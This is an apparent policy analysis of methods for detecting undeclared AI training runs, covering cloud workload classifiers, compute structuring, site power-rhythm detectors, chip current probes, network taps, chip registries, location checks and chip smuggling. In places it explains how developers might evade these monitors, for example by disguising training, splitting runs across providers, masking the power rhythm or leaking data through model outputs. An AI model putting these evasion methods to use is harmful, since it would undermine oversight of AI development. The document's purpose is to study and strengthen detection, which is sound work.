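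With 30-second windows, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time across the whole collection, including disguised runs that resembled examples it had learned from. It detected 98.9% of training and raised a false alarm on 3.1% of everything else. It made no mistakes on new runs of ordinary, undisguised jobs. An early version averaged 97.6% when an entire type of ordinary job was new to it, which is probably a better guide to its performance in a commercial cloud. When tested on a chip model left out of the learning set, the classifier was more than 99% accurate every time.

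Most of the test collection was training, but most of a provider's customers may be doing something else, so a false-alarm rate of 3.1% could produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose a provider has 500 customers running inference and five training models. At these rates it would probably flag all five, along with about 15 of the others. It could reduce the false alarms by watching each customer for weeks instead of seconds, but this would not help if a customer's normal work looked like training. It could also require stronger evidence before flagging anyone, at the risk of missing some training runs. A regulator looking for hidden training might prefer to require weaker evidence and accept more false alarms.

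Rahman and Tajdari tested disguises over five rounds. In each round they devised new ways to hide training, then retrained the classifier on the results. They tried 20 families of disguise. Some changed how hard the chips worked, while others imitated other kinds of job or mixed training with inference. A classifier trained only on ordinary jobs caught some families every time and missed one every time. After it was trained on examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time.

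A real evader would probably use a disguise that the classifier had not been trained on, so the researchers also held out each family of disguises in turn and tested the classifier on it. Across the 18 families devised without inside knowledge of the classifier, its average detection rate was 95.2%. It was weaker on some, including one fairly simple disguise that it detected only 59% of the time.

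The other two families came from the last round, in which the evader could study the classifier's inner workings. These disguises evaded the existing classifier up to 94% of the time. After the researchers retrained it on the other disguises but not on these two families, it detected an average of 87% of one and 43% of the other. The 43% is a poor result, but it came from runs that adjusted only a small fraction of an existing model's parameters. Training a large model from scratch leaves a much stronger signal, so the result is more worrying for enforcing rules on modifying models than for finding undeclared runs of 10^25 FLOP.

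The classifier was especially good at detecting disguises that spread training over several chips in one machine. It detected at least 99.6% of them on average, even when they were new to it, partly because the chips had to exchange data. Rahman and Tajdari also give a physical reason to expect disguises to slow or reduce training. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, and therefore more energy. An evader can spread that energy over a longer period but can't avoid using it without doing less training. On a desktop computer, the researchers compared the chip's own readings with those from a plug-in power meter. Some disguises that kept the main processor busy didn't show up in the chip's readings but did increase the power measured at the wall.

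These results may not hold for a cluster of 2,000 chips, since the experiments used at most eight. Communication between machines should make large runs easier to recognise, but nobody can tell from these experiments by how much. The researchers tested only Nvidia chips, so the results provide little evidence about the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. They also did not test inference services handling many users at once, which are among the jobs a provider would most need to distinguish from training.

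Reinforcement learning may be a bigger gap. The experiment's categories of ordinary training don't cover its use on language models, where many of the chips generate the model's attempts at a task. Generating text is the same operation as inference, so a classifier using data from those chips alone could misclassify them as serving users. To recognise the training run, it would have to detect that the text was going to other chips in the cluster and that updated parameters were coming back.

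The experiment also assumes that the readings are genuine. This is reasonable when a cloud company monitors a customer who cannot tamper with its systems. It is much less reasonable when a developer owns the chips and reports on itself. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that whoever controls the software could forge or replay the readings. They reached 97% accuracy using an external power probe on a single chip.

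### Splitting the work

Researchers call splitting a training run across accounts or providers "compute structuring", after the banking practice. The parts may run one after another, each continuing from where the last stopped, or at the same time while exchanging updates.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to find customers who split a large training run into smaller jobs. Each provider first compares every job with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. It labels a job as training if the customer says so or if the job exceeds all three thresholds, and as potentially training if the job exceeds one or two. It ignores jobs that exceed none. The threshold for total operations has to be far below the legal one, because a fragment of a large run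 may be small. Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24 operations for a legal threshold of 10^26.

The next step is to group each customer's flagged jobs and add up the computation used by those that run one after another and those that run in parallel and exchange data. The customer is due for inspection if the total exceeds the legal threshold, or if the jobs' combined speed is high enough to reach it within about three years.

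The speed test catches some training runs split across providers without adding up the parts. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in three years takes about 10^17 FLOP/s, or roughly 260 H100s at 40% utilisation. If a start-up with 2,000 of these chips moved to a new provider every two weeks, each provider would see only about a tenth of the total, but it would also see a cluster running more than seven times faster than the limit.

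Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible if five assumptions hold:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a frontier model.
- Those providers can record the necessary measurements without reading customers' data.
- They can establish who their customers are.
- They report large jobs to one another or to a central authority.
- The developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

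The last assumption explains the three-year limit. Seferis and Fist aim to slow hidden training rather than make it impossible. They would count it as a success if an evader needed three years or more, because by then the leading models would have advanced and regulators would have had time to respond.

Seferis and Fist make a theoretical case for the method and did not test it on real cloud records. Their best point is that a customer disguising a training run can add activity to the job but can't remove the operations that training requires. A large training run will therefore exceed the thresholds whatever else the customer does. A large inference service will exceed them too, but Seferis and Fist accept these false alarms because they expect only a few companies to be able to afford frontier training, so inspectors would have few customers to visit.

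That expectation is reasonable for a threshold at the frontier but not for the EU's. At $2 an hour, 260 H100s cost about $4.6 million a year, which many companies that don't intend to train a large model could afford. A provider could use a classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's to decide which of them to examine more closely, but customers can sometimes evade this kind of test by disguising their training. Rahman and Tajdari argue that the defence against structuring would fail if customers could reliably hide training from each provider.

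### When providers do not share records

The assumption that providers report large jobs to one another or to an authority is the furthest from being met. Seferis and Fist describe such reporting as only partly in place, and the United States proposed a rule that would have required some of it but never adopted it. They think the technical work would be fairly easy because providers already hold the data and could use customer codes instead of names. The difficulty is political, since the United States, the EU and China would all have to cooperate.

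Without shared records, providers could still catch a customer who moved a large cluster from one company to the next, because each would notice the cluster's speed. They would have much more trouble catching a customer who split the cluster among several companies at the same time. If ten providers each supplied 200 of the start-up's 2,000 chips, each would see a small customer below the speed limit, and nobody could add up the orders.

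The remaining clue is the traffic between the parts. Seferis and Fist argue that a training run normally exchanges almost no data with the outside world, so one that sends large amounts at regular intervals should attract attention. But newer training methods have weakened this clue. These methods often reduce the need for communication by a factor of as much as 500, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025). INTELLECT-1, a model with about 10 billion parameters that volunteers and companies trained over the internet in 2024, synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes.

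Even so, the remaining traffic would be substantial for a large model. One copy of a model with 100 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes, is 200 gigabytes. If each site sent a copy every 38 minutes for 145 days, it would send about 1,100 terabytes in total. A provider that looked for this traffic would find it, but would not know what the machines at the other end were doing. The traffic might also have an innocent explanation. Kryś and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google have openly trained models across several data centres. They consider parallel structuring hard to detect unless providers share information, and they think developers could probably mask the pattern as well. Seferis and Fist concede that their method would fail if the parts of a model could train almost independently, though when they wrote, nobody had shown this at the scale of the largest models.

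Heim and colleagues gave a more practical reason to think structuring would be difficult. Each new generation of models has tended to need about ten times the compute of the last. If the legal threshold is just above the current generation, a developer secretly training the next one would have to divide the work among more than ten providers, and few companies can supply that much computing power.

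This argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now. It depends on a threshold close to the frontier, and the EU's threshold of 10^25 has stayed the same while the largest models have grown. Many smaller companies can supply 200 H100s, so the assumption of fewer than ten providers does not hold for fragments of that size. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly describes the idea that frontier training happens in large, identifiable data centres as "increasingly fragile".

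Sharing records would close much of this gap, but only if an authority could match them. Seferis and Fist's method adds up jobs customer by customer, so it would miss ten orders from ten shell companies unless identity checks had already linked them to the same owner. Traffic records could also help link customers. If they showed data regularly leaving one provider's cluster and arriving at another's moments later, the authority would have reason to ask whether the two customers were the same.

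## Measuring power, network traffic and chip activity on site

When a developer owns its data centres, no cloud company can supply independent records, and the developer could forge the readings its chips report. A regulator that doesn't want to rely on the developer's figures must take its own measurements. It could own and seal a current sensor on a power cable or a splitter on an optical fibre, so that the developer couldn't alter the readings through software.

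*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three technical ways to check how a data centre uses its chips: sensors that measure physical quantities such as power, taps that copy network traffic, and security features built into the chips. Operators could add sensors and some kinds of tap to existing data centres, but they might need to replace chips that lack the right security features.

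Someone has to enter the site to install and guard this equipment. Gargiulo and Kulp note that a power probe on a chip requires physical access to the hardware, probably continuous monitoring on site, and regulation of its own. The EU's AI Act and the laws in California, New York and Illinois don't require developers to host such instruments. Without a new law, a regulator would need the operator's consent, and an operator hiding a training run would have strong reason to refuse. The regulator must also know that the site exists, so these methods are of little use for finding an unregistered developer.

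### Counting operations from electricity use

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a site's total electricity use is a poor measure of how much computing it did, because the energy per operation varies widely. In tests on Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip, it ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format. Even with 16-bit numbers alone, it ranged from 1.1 to 2.2 picojoules, largely because some values take more energy to multiply than others.

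A regulator has to accept any total that honest work could explain, and a dishonest operator can use the slack for hidden work. Two limits apply:

energy limit = (declared operations × spread in energy per operation + spread in idle energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

time limit = unused chip time × highest speed of hidden work

The meter cannot rule out hidden work up to the smaller of the energy limit and the time limit. Suppose the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's 16-bit capacity. The energy limit is then about 116% of that capacity. The time limit is the same, because hidden work in 8-bit numbers could run twice as fast in the remaining 58% of the time. In this worst case, the meter could not rule out a hidden workload with more operations than the chip could have done in 16-bit format over the whole period.

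That is a cautious upper bound, but a schedule the researchers constructed still hid at least 41%. The bound falls to 5.9% if the regulator can re-run the declared work, observe the chips' operating settings and impose further restrictions. A cluster of 20,000 H100s could perform about 6.3 × 10^26 operations a year at full speed, and 5.9% of that is still 3.7 × 10^25, enough for three runs at the EU's threshold. A regulator therefore cannot tell from total electricity use whether a developer crossed a legal threshold, but can use second-to-second changes in power to tell what kind of work the chips were doing.

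### The rhythm of a training run

In each cycle, or iteration, of a large training run, the chips compute and then exchange results. Their power draw drops by about 30% during the exchange, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Inference has no such steady cycle, because users' requests arrive and finish at different times.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector that looks for this rhythm using a single meter on the site's power supply. The main difficulty is that the rhythm drifts. All the chips wait for the slowest, so one overheating chip or congested network link can lengthen every iteration. A test that looks for a single fixed frequency soon loses the signal. Their detector follows the frequency as it changes, a technique that engineers developed for sonar:

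1. It cuts five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, compared with the median for that frame.
3. It looks for the path from frame to frame that stays on the strongest fluctuations without jumping around. Each step to a neighbouring frequency costs the path one point:

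   score = (sum of strengths along the path − number of frequency steps) ÷ number of frames

4. It reports training if the best path's score exceeds a threshold.

The Viterbi algorithm, a standard method for such problems, finds the best of the 23^36 possible paths without trying them all. A slowly drifting rhythm scores well because the path can bend to follow it. Inference also produces strong fluctuations, but no single smooth path can follow them.

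The researchers tested the detector on simulated data centres where one large job, either training or inference, used 90% of the power and several small training jobs shared the rest. They set the threshold to give false alarms in 1% of cases without a large training run. The detector found every large training run when the rhythm drifted moderately and 96% when it drifted most. A fixed-frequency test found 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

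A simple meter that takes two readings a second is enough, provided that each reading averages the power over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A billing meter that records consumption every 15 minutes would miss the rhythm entirely.

The researchers also simulated operators who knew how the detector worked and tried to evade it. They tested eight kinds of concealment at various strengths, 46 settings in all, and the detector found at least 95% of runs in 43 of them. Adding random pauses made training take about 2.6 times as long and hid only 24% of five-minute readings. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per iteration hid most readings, and its strongest form hid 73% without slowing the chips.

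However, each operation contributed less to training. A small language model of 30 million parameters trained this way needed 93% more compute to reach the same result, or 81% more after the researchers tuned the training settings. A second form of the method, which hid 55% of readings, needed 267% more. Nobody has measured the increase for a large model. If it were 93%, a start-up with 2,000 chips would need about 280 days for a run that would otherwise take 145, and a run planned at 6 × 10^24 FLOP would end up above the EU's threshold.

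### Combining a day's readings

A false-alarm rate of 1% is too high for a detector that gives a result every five minutes. Such a detector gives 288 results a day, so a compliant site would trigger about three false alarms daily, and a regulator watching 50 such sites would receive about 144.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the readings into a single test. They compare each score with 5,000 simulated readings that contain no large training run, and calculate p, roughly the share that scored at least as high. Each reading then gets a weight:

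e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

The regulator multiplies the weights together as they come in. An ordinary reading with p = 0.5 multiplies the total by about 0.7, one in the top 1% multiplies it by 5, and one that ranks above all 5,000 multiplies it by about 35. The alarm goes off when the product exceeds 1,000, so two such readings at the start would trigger it.

If a site's operator is honest, the weights average no more than 1. If the readings are also independent, the chance that their product will ever exceed 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the regulator watches. The alarm went off on three of 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

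Against the strongest concealment, the combined test caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Watching for months would add little, because for nearly all the missed runs, the evidence did not build up over time. Whether a run was caught depended largely on the speed of its rhythm.

These results all come from simulated power readings. The training simulation draws on published measurements, but the researchers devised the inference model themselves and did not check it against a real site. They also left out training that does not run in synchronised iterations, and batteries large enough to smooth out the site's power use. Data centres may install such batteries anyway to protect the electricity grid. The regulator would then have to put its meter between the batteries and the chips.

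Other periodic loads can look like training. The researchers tested three more elaborate classifiers on five loads that produced no trained model, including a power controller switching on and off and an inference service that received requests in regular bursts. Each classifier labelled each load as training at least 97% of the time. An alarm would therefore justify questioning the operator, who might have an innocent explanation.

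The detector is most useful at sites where the operator declares only inference. If a developer openly trains models at a site, the meter will also pick up legal runs, and it cannot measure how large each run is.

### Probes on individual chips

A sensor next to the chip picks up far more detail than a meter for the whole site. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a coil around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the brief dip in power when the chip updates the model's parameters, a step that inference does not include.

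They then recorded four kinds of disguised training and tested a classifier on each kind after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the runs for three of the kinds. For the fourth, which adjusted only a small part of the model and mixed this with inference, it caught 48% to 88%. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

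This evidence comes from real hardware, and the probe needed only five seconds. But the probe monitored one chip, so a regulator would need 2,000 probes to cover the start-up's cluster in the same way. The regulator could instead fit probes to a random sample of chips, though nobody has tested how well this would work on a cluster.

A classifier that learns from examples of AI training can miss training disguised in new ways. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead built a detector that learned only what the declared work looks like and flagged everything else. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from an H200 GPU running a small model. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

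The weakness of this approach is that the regulator needs a reference recording of honest work from the operator's own chips. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed the best-hidden training completely. It still raised no alarms on honest work, so the regulator would have had no sign of the problem. Inspectors would therefore need to watch the operator make the recordings. They would also need recordings from several days, because with a short reference from one day, the detector flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

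An alarm from this detector means only that the chip is doing something the operator did not declare, which could be a physics simulation. The operator would have to declare every type of work it runs, a much broader duty than reporting models above a compute threshold.

### Recording what enters and leaves

A developer that trains a model in secret still has to get the model, or its answers, out of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would sit on every link between a data centre and the outside world and keep evidence of all data that passes through.

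The device calculates a hash of each batch of data. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data itself. Only the hashes go to the regulator, and the operator keeps the original data. Later, the regulator picks some of the hashes and requires the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there check that the data produces the same hashes, then re-run the declared work to see whether it gives the same output. The regulator does not see customers' messages, and the operator can monitor the regulator's link to check that it carries only hashes.

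An operator might still try to hide data inside a model's ordinary answers. AI models do not always give the same output when re-run, so the check has to tolerate small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could leak about 40 million bits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that makes the models' output exactly repeatable would remove most of this gap, and DeepSeek has published some software of this kind.

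So far the researchers have built only a software simulation of the device. It handled about 39 million bits a second, whereas a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 billion. Faster hardware already exists for other purposes; the German stock exchange uses similar taps to monitor trading. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on a data centre's outside links would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the site. Taps on the links between chips, which could capture the training traffic itself, would cost between 0.2% and 1.5%.

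The taps are useless if data can leave by another route, so the building needs guarding too. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes that monitors continuously watch who enters, which machines they touch, how the cables run and whether the servers emit suspicious radio signals. That level of security is meant for a treaty between rival governments. A regulator overseeing a domestic company can demand records and punish false answers, so it could probably rely on much less security.

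### Chips that log their own work

If a chip kept a trustworthy record of its own activity, an inspector could detect a training run after it had ended. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that the chip's built-in software save a copy of the model parameters held in the chip's memory at random moments, on average once every ten days. The operator would store the copy, and the chip would keep a hash of it. Inspectors would later choose chips at random, read the hashes and ask the operator for records of the training runs that produced those parameters. They would then test whether the recorded data and settings produce the saved parameters. Inspectors could visit the site or have the chips brought to a neutral place.

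Inspectors could check a random sample of chips. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and exceeds a legal threshold by 10^25 FLOP over 30 days. At full speed, this would take about 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of the total. Each of those chips would have a 95% chance of saving at least one copy, so a randomly chosen chip would have about a 3.6% chance of exposing the run. The chance that 63 inspections all miss it is (1 − 0.036)^63, or about 10%. Inspecting 63 chips every 30 days, about 770 a year, would give the regulator a 90% chance of catching the run.

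Copies saved before the run reached the threshold would not prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. Shavit therefore calculated the chance of catching runs that reach at least twice the threshold. He estimated that about 232 inspectors could police runs of about 10^25 FLOP worldwide by checking 232,000 chips a year. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. His estimate assumes a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. A larger stock would require more inspectors, because the number of inspections grows roughly in proportion to the number of chips.

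The scheme depends on chips whose logs cannot be falsified, and on inspectors knowing who owns each chip. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. Chips are also used for work other than AI, and Shavit had no reliable way for the logging software to identify which jobs to record. He expected regulators would have to exempt some chips at first.

Two years later, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) still described certificates of a chip's training compute as something manufacturers could design. Kimpson and colleagues wrote in their 2026 study of total energy use that no monitoring software can yet prove that it is genuine.

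Power sensors are closer to practical use because they work with existing chips. The company Amodo Design hosts H200 chips fitted with current probes for researchers to use, and both chip-level experiments used its equipment. But no AI regulator is known to use power sensors, network taps or chip logs to look for undeclared training runs. No one has published a test of the site-wide detector on a real training cluster, either. Kimpson and colleagues plan one but do not yet have the hardware.

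## Tracking AI chips to their owners

Sensors and network taps only work at sites the regulator already knows about. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centres, and large collections of chips spread over many places, as a separate task from checking known data centres. A regulator could begin that search at the factory and follow the chips to their eventual owners.

### From the factory to the owner

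Very few companies can make AI chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins an AI processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for such chips would be too large and complex to build today. An authority with these companies' production records could know fairly accurately how many AI chips exist, even without knowing where they are.

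The chips then pass through several companies, each of which keeps its own records.

| Step | Record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture and packaging | Number of chips made for each designer | TSMC and the memory makers |
| First sale | Model, quantity and immediate buyer | Nvidia or another chip designer |
| Server assembly | Which chips went into which servers, and who ordered them | Server makers such as Supermicro and Dell |
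| Export | Customs declaration, and a licence where the law requires one | The exporter and both governments |
| Installation | Delivery and support records, sometimes an inspection | The owner, the server maker and sometimes Nvidia |
| Resale | A private invoice, if anyone keeps it | Seller and buyer |

Sales records become less useful after the first sale. Nvidia often sells to server makers, so its invoice may name a company that will never use the chips. The server maker knows its own customer, but that customer may be a distributor. Nobody holds all the records, and the AI laws in Europe and the American states don't require these companies to combine them.

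Customs records cover only goods that cross a border, and World Trade Atlas notes that their product codes cannot separate AI accelerators from ordinary processors and PCs. The records are still useful for rough national totals. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs and production data to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

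### How much of the world's stock has a known owner

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* dataset, the best public count, estimates which companies own the world's leading AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it assigns 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or 78%, to named companies. They call these units chips, but an H100-equivalent is a measure of computing speed, and one of Google's newest chips in the dataset counts as about 2.3.

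Most of the 15.7 million belongs to five American companies, often called hyperscalers: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that they held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The cloud company CoreWeave and Elon Musk's xAI own nearly all of the rest.

Of the remaining 4.5 million H100-equivalents, Epoch attributes about 1.1 million to Chinese companies as a group and 3.4 million to "other" owners, including dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses that run their own AI, and research institutions such as the American national laboratories. Some are well known, such as Tesla, which told investors that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025. But Epoch has no full breakdown, and 3.4 million would be enough for about 1,700 clusters of 2,000 chips, the size of the start-up's. Koopmanschap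 and Barten guess that further research would leave roughly a million with no known owner, still enough for 500 such clusters.

Epoch AI estimated these figures by starting from sales revenue and dividing the chips among buyers, not by following individual chips. According to Epoch, Nvidia has repeatedly said its largest four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts have estimated each customer's share, and Epoch checked some of those estimates against what the companies spent on equipment. CoreWeave was easier to estimate because it is a public company that discloses its power capacity and, for some years, its number of chips. This approach works well for a few huge buyers but provides little information about a private company with 2,000 chips.

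Tallying chips by owner is also error-prone. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error that had inflated its "other" category by about a million H100-equivalents because it had not subtracted some of Oracle's chips from that total. An official registry would need to be far more precise to reveal a single missing cluster.

The ownership data end in December 2025, and the stock has grown quickly since. Epoch finds that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. The world's stock tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were new that year. If sales in 2026 were 2.5 times higher, the total would now be above 50 million. If 22% of the stock still had no named owner, nearly 12 million H100-equivalents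 would be unattributed.

### A registry of chip owners

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements, seven of which include a registry of chip locations. The random inspections Shavit proposes would also need one.

In a simple version, the registry would list each chip's serial number, model, owner and location. Both the seller and the buyer would report every transfer, so the authority could spot a sale that only one of them reported. The authority would add up the speed of each owner's chips and calculate how much training they could do in a year. About 800 H100s at 40% utilisation can do 10^25 FLOP in that time. The authority would then check whether each owner whose chips could do more than that was on its list of developers that had declared a model, and write to those that were missing.

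A registry could give some warning before training starts. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that its hardware began earning income about three months after delivery, although the company later cut this delay to weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Most of the owners on that list would not have trained an undisclosed model. Tesla's chips could perform 10^25 operations in about two and a half days, but software that only drives a car is not a general-purpose model under the EU's AI Act. A national laboratory might use its cluster for physics. Because the registry would show only who had enough chips to train a large model, the authority would still need usage records or on-site measurements to find out whether an owner had trained one.

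The registry would list the chips' owners, who are often not the developers using them. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly all of them owned by other companies. To find a developer that rents its chips, the authority would need the cloud company's customer records. Google, by contrast, owns about five million H100-equivalents, and Epoch's best guess is that its AI laboratory uses slightly less than half. Officials would learn nothing new from Google's entry. The registry would be most useful for finding a mid-sized company that had bought its own chips and never contacted the regulator.

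Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking new chips works almost as well at a low compute threshold as at a high one, because the authority follows every chip from the factory. Finding chips already sold is much harder, but rapid growth would shrink their share of the total. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold each year, chips sold before the end of 2026 would make up only about 40% of the total a year later. A registry that began with new sales would therefore cover most of the world's computing power fairly soon, though a few thousand older chips would still be enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

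### Checking where a chip is

A registry can become wrong as soon as someone moves a chip without reporting it. Location verification is a way to check from a distance. The chip holds a secret cryptographic key, and the authority or manufacturer runs servers in known places. One of these servers sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. The signature proves which chip answered, and the delay limits how far away it can be:

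greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,000 kilometres of that server, which rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. Radio links are faster than fibre, so a cautious authority would allow 1,500 kilometres. Replies to several servers narrow the area further.

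Timing a chip's signed reply is roughly precise enough to tell distant countries apart. It could show whether a chip was in Singapore or just across the strait in Malaysia only if the reply came back in a small fraction of a millisecond. Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route, and the chip needs time to sign, so a chip usually looks farther away than it is even if nobody has tampered with it. An owner can add delay but can't make a signal travel faster than light, so a distant chip can't be made to look close as long as its signing key stays secret. If a chip stops answering, the authority learns only that it is broken, disconnected or somewhere else.

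Dorsey (2026) writes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that the method's developers have demonstrated it on H100s. Nvidia offers data-centre operators optional software, Fleet Intelligence, for monitoring their chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had built a feature that could indicate which country a chip was in. Customers would choose whether to install the feature, so it is unlikely to catch anyone with something to hide.

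The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some kind of location check for exported chips. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 0, according to Legis1, and would give the Commerce Department 180 days to set requirements. The draft allows inspections, company statements or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A statement from the chips' holder would be much weaker evidence than a signed reply from the chips.

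The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's staff had privately said they could do it, though never in writing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that chips already send out data on their temperature and power use, so adding location would take little work. It also complains that the industry opposes deploying the technology and then cites the lack of deployment as a reason to doubt it. The complaint is fair, but nobody has yet shown how often the method would raise false alarms across millions of chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that a compulsory location feature could give attackers a new way into the chips.

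In July 2026, *Tech* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the bill was likely to be added to the Senate's annual defence bill with two other chip measures. Congress had still not settled the matter on 3 December, when Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) described renewed interest in limiting sales. The Senate version would also order a study of further security features, including ways to verify what a chip is being used for, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. That study may eventually matter more to an AI regulator than the location rule, because a chip can train an undeclared model at its declared location.

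### How many chips smugglers have moved

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers have good reason to break the chain of records linking chips to their owners, so how often they succeed shows how well tracking works against deliberate evasion.

To estimate the scale of chip smuggling, researchers at the think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Among listings that stated the seller's stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for single cards. These figures implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though the researchers called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Using press reports as well, they estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips during 2024, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000.

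Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) approached the problem from both ends. Its first estimate started from chips that prosecutors or journalists said had gone missing outside China, about 282,000 H100-equivalents in all. The calculation has this form:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that came to light

For example, if 130,000 of the alleged total reached China and a quarter of all smuggling was discovered, the true figure would be 520,000. Epoch used a range of values for each input and got a median of about 530,000.

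The second estimate multiplied the number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each sold in a year, then allowed for buyers who imported chips directly, which gave about 700,000. Combining the two, Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is about 3% of the world's stock but perhaps a third of China's.

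The share of smuggling that became known is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch assumed a median of about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for anything from 10% to at least 60%. Quoting 25% as a measured detection rate for chip smuggling is therefore a mistake. Epoch reasonably avoided a very low figure because catching a repeat offender often exposes earlier shipments too.

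Trade statistics can point to possible chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. But countries often record the same trade differently, so the gap does not prove smuggling or show who was responsible.

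### How investigators exposed the schemes

Two companies account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch's list of alleged cases. The larger case involves Supermicro, an American server maker. In 2026, federal prosecutors charged several of its employees with sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to another company, which allegedly passed them on to China. According to the indictment, at least $510 million worth arrived there in April and May 2025. The buyer lacked the space to store or use the servers it ordered, so comparing its orders with its data centres would have raised questions. The Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the company long before the charges became public.

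The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that American and Singaporean authorities have been investigating. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips, about 50,000, would be enough for 25 clusters of the start-up's size. Nobody has proved where they went, and Epoch says it is possible that none reached China.

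In a smaller case, payments gave investigators a lead. In August 2025, US prosecutors charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a California company that Epoch links to about 1,600 H100s. The company's export records named freight firms in Singapore and Malaysia as the recipients, but the money came from Hong Kong and mainland China. A US export officer in Singapore also could not confirm that one large order had arrived there.

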